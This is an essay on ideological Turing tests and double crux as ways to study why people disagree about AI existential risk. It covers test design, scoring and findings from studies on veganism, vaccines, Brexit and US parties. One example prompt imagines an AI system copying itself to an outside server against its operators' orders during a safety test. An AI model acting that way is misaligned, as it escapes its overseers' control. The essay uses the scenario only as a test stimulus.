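# Ideological Turing tests and double crux as probes of disagreement about AI risk

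## The disagreement about AI risk and the two exercises meant to explain it

Some researchers think there is a substantial chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to human extinction, or to a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Others who know the same arguments think the chance is tiny. The ideological Turing test and double crux are two exercises for finding out why they disagree. In an ideological Turing test, a person states a view they reject, and people who hold the view judge whether the statement could have come from one of them. In double crux, two people look for a more basic question on which they also disagree, and whose answer would change one or the other's mind about the original dispute.

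Both exercises began outside the debate about AI. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, during an argument about American politics. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed double crux for disagreements of almost any kind.

Forecasts of AI risk differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on 22 people who spent eight weeks on the subject in the spring of 2023. By the end, the median "concerned" participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, roughly 170 times the 0.12% given by the median "sceptic". The labels refer only to how high or low participants' forecasts were. One participant who wrote "I consider that I'm risk concerned" was grouped with the sceptics only because of a lower forecast.

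Some of the gap could in principle come from wording. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. One reader who commented on the results thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and otherwise gave probabilities close to those of the concerned group. Someone like that could look like a sceptic or not, depending on the question. But the participants in 2023 all answered the same question and still ended up more than a hundredfold apart, so at least one of the groups must be far off.

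Each side often says that the other has not understood it, and the institute included this possibility in the first hypothesis it tested. If misunderstanding causes the disagreement, better explanation should bring the forecasts closer together as people learn each other's arguments. People also say that the two sides want different things, in which case explanation may not help much.

### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

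The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them is not content to let the conflict stand. They disagree in attitude when their desires, plans or feelings cannot all be satisfied together and at least one of them wants to make them compatible. Two friends who want to dine together disagree in attitude if one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants somewhere quiet, even if they agree about which restaurants have music.

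Another of Stevenson's examples is closer to the disagreement about AI risk. John's mother does not want him to play football because she worries about the dangers. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. More injury statistics will not settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same ones.

Suppose two people would each stop an AI project if it carried more than a 1% chance of killing everyone. One puts the chance at 20% and the other at 0.1%, so they disagree about whether to stop. This is a belief disagreement, and evidence about the chance could in principle resolve it. Now suppose both put the chance at 1%, but one thinks the cures and wealth AI might bring justify the risk, while the other thinks nobody may take such a gamble with other people's lives. This is a value disagreement, and a better forecast would not resolve it.

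Stevenson's "attitude" covers every way of being for or against something, even a preference for quiet restaurants. Value disagreement about AI risk is narrower, because it concerns what matters or how much risk is acceptable.

People can disagree in their forecasts but agree about how much risk is tolerable, or the reverse. Some of the 2023 sceptics, for instance, gave much lower forecasts than the concerned group but seem to have been rather close to it in how much risk they would tolerate. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

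More often the two kinds of disagreement are mixed. Stevenson's own example was a wage dispute. The union wants a rise and the company opposes it, which is a conflict of attitude, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has gone up and what the company can afford. Attitudes can also shape beliefs, as when people who would like to win the lottery come to think they will. The influence runs the other way too, and employees who learn what their chief executive earns may start to disapprove. So a person's forecast about AI is a belief, but their attitudes may have shaped it along with the evidence.

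### Caplan's proposal

Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, an economist and a prominent liberal in the American sense. Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can say what a conservative would argue, "because people like me actually do listen", whereas conservatives asked for the liberal or Keynesian case "can't get it remotely right". Caplan, a libertarian, found this self-congratulatory but thought Krugman had a point. He pointed out on the economics website Econlib on 20 June 2011 that people can measure who understands whom instead of arguing about it.

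Caplan modeled his test on Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge converses with a human and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's version, he would join a chat room with five liberals who hold doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians with similar training, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting. Caplan offered to bet money that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

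Caplan added some conditions to make the comparison fair. Intellectuals should compete with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, and the contestants should come from the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a theory in political philosophy would tell us little. Caplan was confident because a libertarian cannot get through a leading economics programme without learning Keynesian arguments, but a liberal can get through it without learning libertarian ones. One reader drew a less flattering conclusion from this kind of asymmetry, which is that people with minority views pick up the majority's views just by living among them. A win might then reflect exposure more than open-mindedness.

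Caplan also argued that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to accepting it. Caplan allowed that this criterion is imperfect. In the disagreement about AI risk, it counts against the case for concern when sceptics can explain that case and still reject it, and against the sceptical case when concerned people can do the same. If people on both sides can do this, it is hard to say which position the evidence favours.

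A week later, on Econlib (2011), Caplan listed the questions most likely to unmask an impostor, including questions about recent news and personalities, questions that call for a political mood, and questions that require familiarity with how a subculture talks. He expected to do badly on several of them. A reader objected that the test was drifting from its purpose of finding out whether people can articulate their opponents' beliefs, since sharing their interests or faking their feelings is acting. The objection seems right, but a question can test both at once. Caplan noted that a request for arguments also implicitly tests whether the impostor knows what the other side takes for granted, and someone who defends at length a point that real believers never bother to defend has missed something about the view.

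Later definitions of the ideological Turing test differ in emphasis. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Ideological Turing test*, describes it as a test of the ability to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do. Multicore's LessWrong entry, *Ideological Turing Tests*, emphasizes passing for a true believer and treats success as a sign of deep understanding. Multicore also distinguishes the test from steelmanning, which means building the strongest possible version of a view. A steelman may include arguments that no holder of the view has ever used, which would be a mistake in an imitation even if the arguments were good.

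### The older demand to restate an opponent

The idea behind the ideological Turing test is much older than its name. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers described it in a 1951 talk at Northwestern University, which is the subject of The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025). Rogers and Roethlisberger's *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (1991), a reprint of a 1952 article, gives a practical rule for arguments in which each person, before speaking, must restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "to that speaker's satisfaction". Rogers warned that this is far harder than it sounds. He imagined labour and management each stating the other's case until the other side agreed that it was accurate, and he thought they would then almost surely reach some reasonable solution.

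Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who took the idea from Rogers, devoted the last part of *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) to the ethics of debate, including a chapter titled "The Assurance of Understanding". The philosopher Daniel Dennett later turned Rapoport's advice into a short list of rules, which The Marginalian (2014) reprints. A critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target says "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The critic should next list the points of agreement, mention anything learned from the target, and only then criticise.

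Caplan changed who does the judging. Under Rogers's rule, the opponent knows who is speaking and can correct the summary until it is right. This helps the conversation but makes the test lenient, since people may accept a fair attempt out of courtesy. Caplan's voters do not know which of the six people is the impostor, so they cannot go easy on the impostor out of courtesy.

### Double crux

People can understand a position and still not know which part of it to argue about. Double crux is meant to help them find that part. The exercise comes from the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around LessWrong and a few other blogs in the 2000s and after. Its members try to use probability theory and psychology to form truer beliefs and act on them more effectively. The community overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety, and CFAR began as an offshoot of the Machine Intelligence Research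 Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. These ties help explain why double crux came to be used in arguments about AI risk.

CFAR was already teaching the technique at its workshops when one of its staff, Sabien (2017), described it in *Double crux*, published on LessWrong on 2 January 2017. The copy on CFAR's website credits several colleagues with experiments in how to run the exercise and lists existential risk among the topics it might help with.

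A crux is a belief such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux that both sides share and on which they disagree. Sabien's example concerns school uniforms:

If two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms, a double crux could be whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

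One person supports uniforms and believes they blur class distinctions, and the other disagrees on both points. Each would change their mind about uniforms if their belief about class distinctions turned out to be wrong. "Double crux" also refers to the procedure for finding such a belief, in which each person searches their own reasons and the two then compare them.

Finding the shared crux counts as success even before anyone knows the answer. The two people have replaced a question about what schools should do with one that somebody could study, and agreed on what would follow from each result. The example works, though, because both of them care about class distinctions among children. An opponent who thought schools shouldn't tell children what to wear could accept every finding about class and still oppose uniforms.

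CFAR's handbook starts from a hopeful premise. In *Double Crux*, Sabien writes that if two people who disagree are moral, intelligent and capable of mature reasoning, "they must have different underlying beliefs", since otherwise they would already agree. The handbook supports this by citing Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that ideally rational reasoners, under certain assumptions, should not go on disagreeing. The handbook also describes double crux as tentative and not yet formally studied.

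### From lasting disagreement to values

Used together, the two exercises look like a process of elimination. If concerned people and sceptics can each state the other's view so well that its holders accept the statement as genuine, misunderstanding does not seem to be what divides them. If they then search for a shared crux and find none, or find one and hardly change their minds, an observer might conclude that they disagree about values rather than facts.

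The idea that people can agree on the facts, or understand each other, and still be in conflict has a respectable tradition. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson held that science can normally settle disagreements in belief, but that even perfect agreement over the facts may leave attitudes in conflict. John Gabarro, a Harvard professor of management, wrote in a commentary for the 1991 reprint of Rogers's article that Rogers had been too optimistic in assuming that understanding amounts to resolution. Gabarro thought understanding can improve a negotiation but cannot resolve a conflict by itself.

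Caplan and Sabien would interpret the same outcome differently. Caplan would consider a view more likely to be wrong if people can explain it and still reject it. Sabien would conclude that good and intelligent people who still disagree have differing beliefs they haven't yet uncovered. Experiments, better forecasting questions and waiting might narrow the dispute over AI if it is about beliefs. But if it is about values, experiments won't settle it, and people who want a common policy will have to bargain or vote over how much risk to accept.

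## Setting up an ideological Turing test on AI risk

Passing an ideological Turing test is evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of a disagreement only if the test was hard enough that people could fail it. Its difficulty depends on whose view the writers imitate, what they have to write, who judges them and what help they can get.

Leah Libresco, then an atheist who blogged about religion, ran into most of the difficulties when she held an early full-scale test in 2011. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, described the plan. Fifteen people, some atheists and some Christians, answered four questions about atheism as atheists, then four about Christianity as Christians. Readers voted on which answers were genuine. Libresco planned prizes for the atheist who best passed as a Christian and the Christian who best passed as an atheist.

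Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012) reports the results for the Christian answers. Libresco's imitation convinced 78% of the 93 Christian judges, more than any real Christian did. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%, but Jeannine, a real Christian, convinced only 30%. Excluding one entrant whom Libresco listed as both atheist and Christian, genuine entries convinced an average of nearly 59% of the Christian judges, and imitations 49%. The 85 atheist judges believed the imitations (55%) slightly more often than the genuine entries (53%).

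The Christians did much better at imitating atheists. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco blamed her own questions about atheism, which she called boring and easy to guess. One Catholic won easily because many atheist judges assumed no Christian could like the webcomic SMBC. The next year she asked odder questions, and the answers varied so much that some atheists called one another fakes.

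### Whose view to imitate

People in the same group, concerned or sceptical, can reach similar forecasts for incompatible reasons. One sceptic may think AI as capable as humans is a century away, while another expects it within ten years and thinks it will be easy to control. Someone who tries to imitate "a sceptic" might combine the two views and sound like neither person. Some concerned people worry mostly about AI escaping human control, and others about people using it to seize power.

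Libresco's contest had the same problem. A liberal Christian complained that her honest answers had scored badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. One of Libresco's readers added that the two labels may not be equally broad, which would make one side harder to guess than the other.

One solution is to imitate a named person. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments of individuals, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable. It splits Yudkowsky's position into dozens of numbered premises, including that companies train AI systems on computers connected to the internet and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit human and technical weaknesses in security. A writer imitating Yudkowsky can get each premise right or wrong. But a pass shows only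 that the writer understands Yudkowsky, and a target who has published a lot is easy to copy.

The other solution is to define the group narrowly. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" and one that saw it as a "controllable tool". Those who had never heard of terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off) were notably less concerned. So the definition should also specify how much members have read. A sceptic who has studied the case for concern has different reasons for doubt from one who has never come across it, and an imitation of the well-read sceptic may not convince the other.

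A workable target group might be machine-learning researchers who know the main arguments for AI risk, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 below 1%, and expect that people will be able to control advanced AI.

The sceptical position is also harder to study. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously, and critics have mostly made their arguments in the popular media. A concerned writer therefore has less to learn from than a sceptical one. The organiser can reduce this difference by giving both sides reading lists of similar length and by choosing sceptics who have explained their views in detail.

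### Imitating a view without improving it

Writers should know before they start that their task is to describe the other side's view accurately, not to build a steelman. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, defends this priority for arguments in general in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022). He says that what a person believes is a factual question, and that replacing a mistaken belief with a more plausible one makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's actions harder to understand. He therefore thinks people should mostly try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests and look for cruxes, and steelman only when they want to think up new arguments.

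Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments others have steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for work on AI risk, found it unsatisfying to engage with steelmanned versions of his arguments, "which rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky made an exception for people who openly offer a steelman to show what they themselves assume.

Suppose a sceptic thinks AI is safe because engineers will fix problems as they appear. A concerned critic finds this weak and writes instead that AI progress will slow down as training gets more expensive. That may be a better reason for doubt, but it doesn't describe the view of this sceptic, who may expect fast progress. The better argument is more useful for working out whether AI is dangerous, and *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a 2024 reply to Bensinger, defends steelmanning as the ordinary practice.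 But Bensinger seems right to favour passing the ideological Turing test when the aim is to find out why two people disagree.

Small differences in the wording of the instructions matter. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) deliberately asked participants for three reasons that an opponent "might give" rather than three good reasons.

### Four levels of difficulty

Suppose a concerned writer has to imitate the sceptical researchers defined earlier. The easiest task is to list their arguments:

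> List the three reasons these researchers would be most likely to give for putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 below 1%.

Brand and colleagues worked at this level, on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Lists take a few minutes to write and are easy to compare, so they suit a test with hundreds of participants. But a writer who has once heard a sceptic say "we can just switch it off" can list it without knowing how much weight sceptics give it or how they would defend it.

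The second level is a persuasive statement:

> Write as one of these researchers. In 300 to 400 words, persuade an undecided colleague that AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe this century.

Now the writer has to decide which argument matters most, connect it to the others, and leave out whatever sceptics take for granted. This is harder, but it partly measures debating skill. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes debates in which people argued for randomly assigned sides, and whether they agreed with their side had no significant effect. Judges also can't question the writer of a prepared statement. A reader of Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that writing a paragraph isn't very different, and wanted judges to be able to ask why.

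At the third level an interviewer does ask, with questions the writer has not seen:

> You say people will be able to control advanced AI. Suppose a company earns most of its revenue from a system that its engineers have begun to distrust. Who would switch it off, and what evidence would make you doubt that they could?

In an interview, each question depends on the previous answer, so the writer has to work out how the view applies to cases its holders may never have written about. Someone who has learned the sceptics' conclusions but not their reasons will probably start to contradict themselves or drift towards what a concerned person would say. Interviews are slow and hard to compare, so it helps to ask everyone the same one or two follow-up questions.

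The fourth level is prediction:

> Next week these researchers will read a report that an AI system copied itself to an outside server during a safety test, after its operators had told it not to. Predict the median change in their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, and the main reason they will give for changing or keeping them.

For a real test, the organiser would pick a genuine report too recent for anyone in the group to have published a reaction. The researchers would read it and answer, and the organiser would compare their answers with the writer's prediction. This tests whether the writer knows what sceptics would count as evidence, which sceptics often don't spell out, rather than whether the writer can sound like one. A concerned person who predicts a large change and sees none has learned that the sceptics' confidence depends on something else. Members of the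 group should also predict their colleagues' answers, because they may not be very good at it either, and it would be unfair to expect more of an outsider.

### Judges, and keeping style from giving the writer away

The judges should hold the target view. In Libresco's Christian round, the atheists could not tell the real Christians from the impostors, so their votes mostly showed what atheists expect Christians to sound like. If the target is a named person, such as Yudkowsky, he could not judge blind because he would recognise his own writing. He could instead write the genuine text and leave the judging to people who share his view and know his work.

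Judges also must not know who wrote each answer. Soon after Caplan proposed the test, he posted on Econlib his own attempt to sound like a conservative and the economist Brad DeLong's attempt to sound like a follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. A commenter pointed out that these were not really tests, because both men had signed their attempts.

Too many texts will wear the judges out. A reader complained to Caplan on Econlib that it was impossible to keep Libresco's fifteen participants straight. In 2012 Libresco gave each entry its own survey, and the number of judges dropped steeply as people got tired, she reports in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012). A single survey would have let her calculate each judge's accuracy, but it would have required a bigger commitment from them. She wanted to show the entries in random order but lacked the software.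 An organiser today could easily give each judge six or eight texts, drawn at random from a larger pool and shuffled.

The genuine texts need as much care as the imitations. A Catholic who took part in one of Libresco's contests wrote on Patheos that she had avoided her usual examples and language so that readers would not recognise her, and that her real answer then felt fake to her. She thought true details from her own life might have made her atheist answer more convincing. A commenter on Libresco's account of the contests argued that real Christians who want votes may write what they think a typical Christian would say, and then an impostor only has to imitate a stereotype. The commenter suggested collecting the genuine answers from people who don't know they will be part of a test. For AI risk, an organiser could ask some researchers for a short statement of their views, and only afterwards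 ask permission to use it in the test.

Judges look for very different kinds of clues. Caplan described his own in Bet On It's *Judge the Religious Turing Test*, when he voted in Libresco's contest. He took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and a long discussion of the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) as a sign of a Christian, because he had rarely heard atheists make much of it. Judges ought to use clues like the second, which is about which arguments matter to people who hold the view, while the first is mostly about what someone has read. A sceptic imitating Yudkowsky might similarly devote a paragraph to whether machines will become conscious, although Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on it.

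The organiser can remove some of the less useful clues by setting a narrow length range and banning autobiography. A reader of Experimental History picked out one statement as real without finishing it, because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote. In Libresco's contest, the phrase "when I was in seminary" persuaded one judge because they didn't expect an atheist to dare invent it.

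Brand and colleagues edited every argument into the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles", and deleted sarcastic remarks about the other side. In a test on AI risk, an editor who does not know which texts are genuine could also replace "instrumental convergence" with a plain description. This fits Bensinger's view that what counts is understanding the substance, not imitating someone's jargon or speech patterns. But the editor should leave in mistakes that may show a lack of understanding. A writer who uses a technical term wrongly may have misunderstood the argument, and one who cannot state a view without mocking it may not have grasped why anyone believes it.

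### Memorised answers

The economist Noah Smith argued in 2014 on his blog, Noahpinion, that people can pass the test without understanding anything. He compared it to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Smith thought a rulebook would not work for a real Turing test, because conversation is too open-ended, but could work for an ideology, which has a limited set of questions and answers. His example was the claim in Austrian economics that "humans act". He copied a defence of it from the website of the Mises Institute, an Austrian-school organisation, and said he could reword it well enough to fool an Austrian economist while having no idea what it meant.

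Smith also mentioned Alan Sokal, a physicist who got a nonsensical article into a journal of cultural studies. Readers replied that the editors said they had published it because a physicist wrote it, and would have rejected it from someone in the humanities. If so, the example is weaker than it looks, because Sokal passed as a friendly outsider rather than as someone in their field.

The best reply to Smith came from a reader who had taken mathematics exams. Memorising theorems and practice problems helps students to some extent, but professors usually include a question altered enough to require real insight. The reader doubted that this would work in every subject, but it should work for AI risk, because new systems and incidents keep raising questions that nobody has a stock answer to. Someone who had only memorised a defence of scepticism could not use it to predict how sceptics will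 react to next week's report. Smith's objection is still a good one against lists and prepared statements, so a pass at those levels is weak evidence of understanding.

Smith also complained that people mostly mention the test to make an opponent adopt their terms and premises. He did accept that trying to understand opponents well enough to pass it is worthwhile.

### Incentives and language models

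Writers with nothing to gain may not try very hard, and their failure is then weak evidence of what they understand. Libresco offered prizes, and in 2013 she had winners from opposite sides choose books for each other, according to Patheos. An organiser could also pay imitators for each judge they convince. The writers of genuine texts should get a flat fee, so they have no reason to play to a stereotype.

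A reader of Experimental History proposed a more revealing scheme. Some of the Democrats imitating Republicans would earn $10 for every Republican they convinced and lose $10 for every Democrat. For the others, the payments would be reversed. If the two parties understood each other, both tasks would be impossible, because the same texts would convince everyone. In a test on AI risk, an imitation of a concerned person that fooled only sceptics would show what sceptics wrongly believe about concerned people.

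Money also makes it more tempting to have a language model write the essay. Current models can produce a persuasive statement of either side in seconds, so an unsupervised essay no longer shows that the person who submitted it understands that side.

Judges cannot be relied on to notice when a language model has written an answer. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by language models from news written by people. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants did better than chance at identifying the source of a justification for a choice, but were right less than 75% of the time.

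Models can also imitate particular people. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, gave GPT-4 Turbo questions from a BBC debate programme and the opening paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article. British adults rated the model's answers as more authentic than what the 112 speakers had really said, though the comparison somewhat favoured the model because the speakers were talking live and under pressure. However, the researchers looked closely at some of the answers whose content differed from the original, and about 26% of these took a position entirely different from the speaker's own, according to Dolan (2026) in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*. Members of the public did not catch this, which is another reason to use judges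 who know the target well.

Anthropic wants its model Claude to pass the ideological Turing test on political questions. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), this means that people on each side should find their own views fairly stated in what Claude writes about them. For the evaluation in the same post, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, mostly about American politics, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores don't establish whether a model passes an ideological Turing test, because it could in principle score well by caricaturing both sides equally. People who hold the views would have to judge its answers.

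An organiser who wants to test people can supervise the writing, question the writers live or ask them for predictions. Supervised writing in a room without internet access is the simplest option. The organiser can then be fairly certain that the writer produced the text, but not that they understood it, since they could have memorised an AI-written essay beforehand. Keeping the prompt secret until the session makes memorising one harder.

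Live questioning deals better with memorised answers, but not over text chat, where the writer can pass each question to a model. Follow-up questions may not expose this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators could type whatever they liked to a person and a machine at the same time, and models still passed. Questioning the writer face to face prevents them from using a model, but a judge who is present may recognise them. An interviewer can instead question the writer in the supervised room and send a transcript to the blind judges.

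A writer at home can still ask a model for a prediction. But the organiser checks the prediction against what the target actually says, so a plausible invention of the kind Herbold and colleagues found would count as a mistake. The organiser can also have a model make the same predictions from the same reading list for comparison. A concerned person who does no better than the model may still understand the sceptics, but has not shown more than anyone could get by asking a chatbot.

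The most convincing setup is probably a supervised session with live questions and a few predictions at the end. Writers could still use a language model to prepare, since if they can then answer unfamiliar questions without help, they have learned the view.

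## Scoring the test and what measured tests have found

Researchers have used three criteria to decide whether an imitation passes. Under Caplan's original rule, it passes if blind judges cannot tell it from genuine texts. For the other two, judges say whether they agree with a text rather than guess who wrote it. Under the relative criterion, an imitation passes if people who hold the view agree with it as much as with genuine texts. Under the absolute criterion, it passes if they agree with it outright.

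The same text can pass under one scoring rule and fail under another. Suppose a writer who is concerned about AI risk imitates a sceptic by writing "People have often been wrong about new technology, and nobody knows what AI will do." Most sceptics would agree, so the sentence passes the absolute criterion. But it fails the relative criterion if they agree more strongly with genuine texts that explain why engineers will be able to control AI, as they might. A judge looking for impostors may also find it suspiciously vague. A better-informed writer could produce a text in which sceptics agree with every sentence, and still be identified by a phrase that no sceptic uses.

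Style has little effect on agreement ratings, which is an advantage if the aim is to measure understanding. But bland statements tend to score well. Having both sides rate every text helps identify them. If concerned people agree with the sentence about new technology as readily as sceptics do, it doesn't describe what divides them.

### Can the judges tell?

In a hypothetical test, sceptical judges read 20 genuine texts and 20 imitations. They label 14 of the genuine texts (70%) and 12 of the imitations (60%) as genuine, so they are right about 14 genuine texts and 8 imitations, or 22 of the 40 texts (55%).

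The percentage of right answers can mislead, because some judges believe almost everything they read and others almost nothing. Psychologists use a measure called d-prime to separate the ability to tell texts apart from the habit of answering "real". To calculate it, convert each percentage to a z-score (the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it) and subtract:

d-prime = z(share of genuine texts called real) − z(share of imitations called real)

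d-prime = z(0.70) − z(0.60) = 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27

A d-prime of zero means that the judges cannot tell the texts apart. Judges who classified 84% of each kind correctly would score about 2, so 0.27 indicates a weak ability to discriminate. Very trusting judges, who call 95% of genuine texts and 90% of imitations real, are right only 52.5% of the time. But their d-prime is 0.36, so they discriminate slightly better than the judges who scored 0.27. The Christian judges in Libresco's contest, who believed 59% of genuine entries and 49% of imitations, score about 0.25.

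Forty judgments are too few to establish that the judges could not tell the difference. If they get 22 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 40% to 69%, which is consistent both with guessing and with being right two times in three. If the judges' true accuracy were 60%, a standard significance test on 40 judgments would fail to detect that they did better than chance about four times in five.

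To show that judges cannot tell, the organiser has to decide in advance how close to chance is close enough, and then collect enough judgments to rule out anything further away. Suppose accuracy must lie within 10 points of chance, between 40% and 60%. The usual method tests the result against each limit separately, at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of success when the judges really are guessing, the number of judgments needed is

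n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 214

Here 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, 1.282 from allowing a 10% chance of failure at each limit, and 0.25 is the variance of a coin flip. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many judgments. An organiser who doesn't mind if imitations are more convincing than genuine texts, as Libresco's imitation was, only has to rule out accuracy above 60%, which takes about 155 judgments.

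These figures assume that every judgment is independent, which is rarely true. If each judge reads eight texts, and judges differ a little in skill (a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same judge), the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35, to about 290, or 37 judges. Reusing texts is usually a bigger problem, because some texts are much more convincing than others. A thousand judges reading the same two imitations would show how convincing those two are, but little about whether concerned people in general understand sceptics.

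### Imitated arguments about veganism, vaccines and Brexit

Brand and colleagues scored imitations by how much raters agreed with them, and set both a relative and an absolute criterion before collecting data. They recruited 600 writers, 100 on each side of three British disputes. Each writer listed three reasons for their own side and three for the other. Another 1,200 people then rated 60 arguments each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing which side the writers were on. Each argument received ratings from ten people on each side.

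An imitation met the absolute criterion each time a rater who held the imitated view gave it a 6 ("agree") or 7. It met the relative criterion if the rating was at least as high as the average that holders of the view gave to genuine arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writers | View they imitated | Holders' average rating of genuine arguments | Holders' average rating of imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
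|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | Against the vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Opponents of the vaccines | For the vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

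Non-vegans seem to understand vegans far better than vegans understand them by the absolute criterion, but the two groups do equally well by the relative criterion. The results differ because vegan raters agreed strongly with nearly all arguments for veganism, while non-vegan raters were lukewarm about arguments against it and even rated arguments for veganism slightly higher (4.55). Presumably many people eat meat without having a case for it that they care to defend. A vegan who reproduced a typical non-vegan's reasons perfectly would therefore usually get lukewarm ratings and fail the absolute criterion.

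The relative criterion is fairer, but because it rounds the average, a tiny difference can change who passes. Non-vegans' average of 4.49 rounds down to 4, so a vegan's imitation could pass with "neither agree nor disagree". Had the average been 4.51, the threshold would have been 5, and the vegans' pass rate would have been between 32% and 71%. Comparing the imitations' average directly with the genuine arguments' average would be better. By that measure, vegans did almost perfectly, while both sides of the vaccine dispute fell well short.

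Brand and colleagues concluded that mutual understanding was high, but they left open whether a pass rate of 54% or 71% is surprisingly good or bad. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often genuine arguments reach the same threshold. Many must fall below it, since the threshold is roughly the average for genuine arguments. In all six comparisons, holders of a view agreed somewhat less with the imitations than with the genuine arguments, so the imitators understood their opponents well but not perfectly.

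The researchers found no evidence that people who read a lot about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did better, though they had expected this. In the vaccine dispute, people who talked more often to opponents did slightly worse. The same was true of veganism under the absolute criterion, but that criterion put vegans at a disadvantage, and vegans probably discuss veganism more than other people do. The researchers also suggest that people may misremember how much they read, or may read only their own side.

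People who passed thought better of their opponents, but on veganism the size of this effect depended heavily on the pass criterion. Under the absolute criterion, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. Vegans are probably more likely than non-vegans to see the other side's behaviour as immoral, and they were much more likely to fail the absolute criterion. If so, most of the apparent effect of understanding was a difference between vegans and non-vegans.

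### Imitated Democrats and Republicans

In a study published on Experimental History, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked judges Caplan's original question. They had 902 American Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the sides at random, so about half the writers were pretending. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. The judges, another 746 people, each read 16 statements and were paid for correct guesses about which were real.

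The readers did no better than chance, with a d-prime close to zero, and they called too many statements real. They made nearly 12,000 judgments, so this study, unlike the example with 40 judgments, was large enough to rule out much ability to tell real statements from fake ones. About half of the judgments were on statements written in the name of the reader's own party, and readers were no better at spotting impostors there than in the other party.

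Confident readers were right no more often than other readers. Writers guessed the average success rate correctly, but their predictions of their own success had no relation to how many readers they convinced. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. Age, education and having friends in the other party made a difference of five percentage points at most.

The pretenders' statements did differ from the genuine ones in ways that human readers missed. Nichols tried several statistical methods on the statements, and most failed. But one, a form of regression that selects the most useful predictors, identified about 70% of them correctly, and adding an early language model called BERT improved on that.

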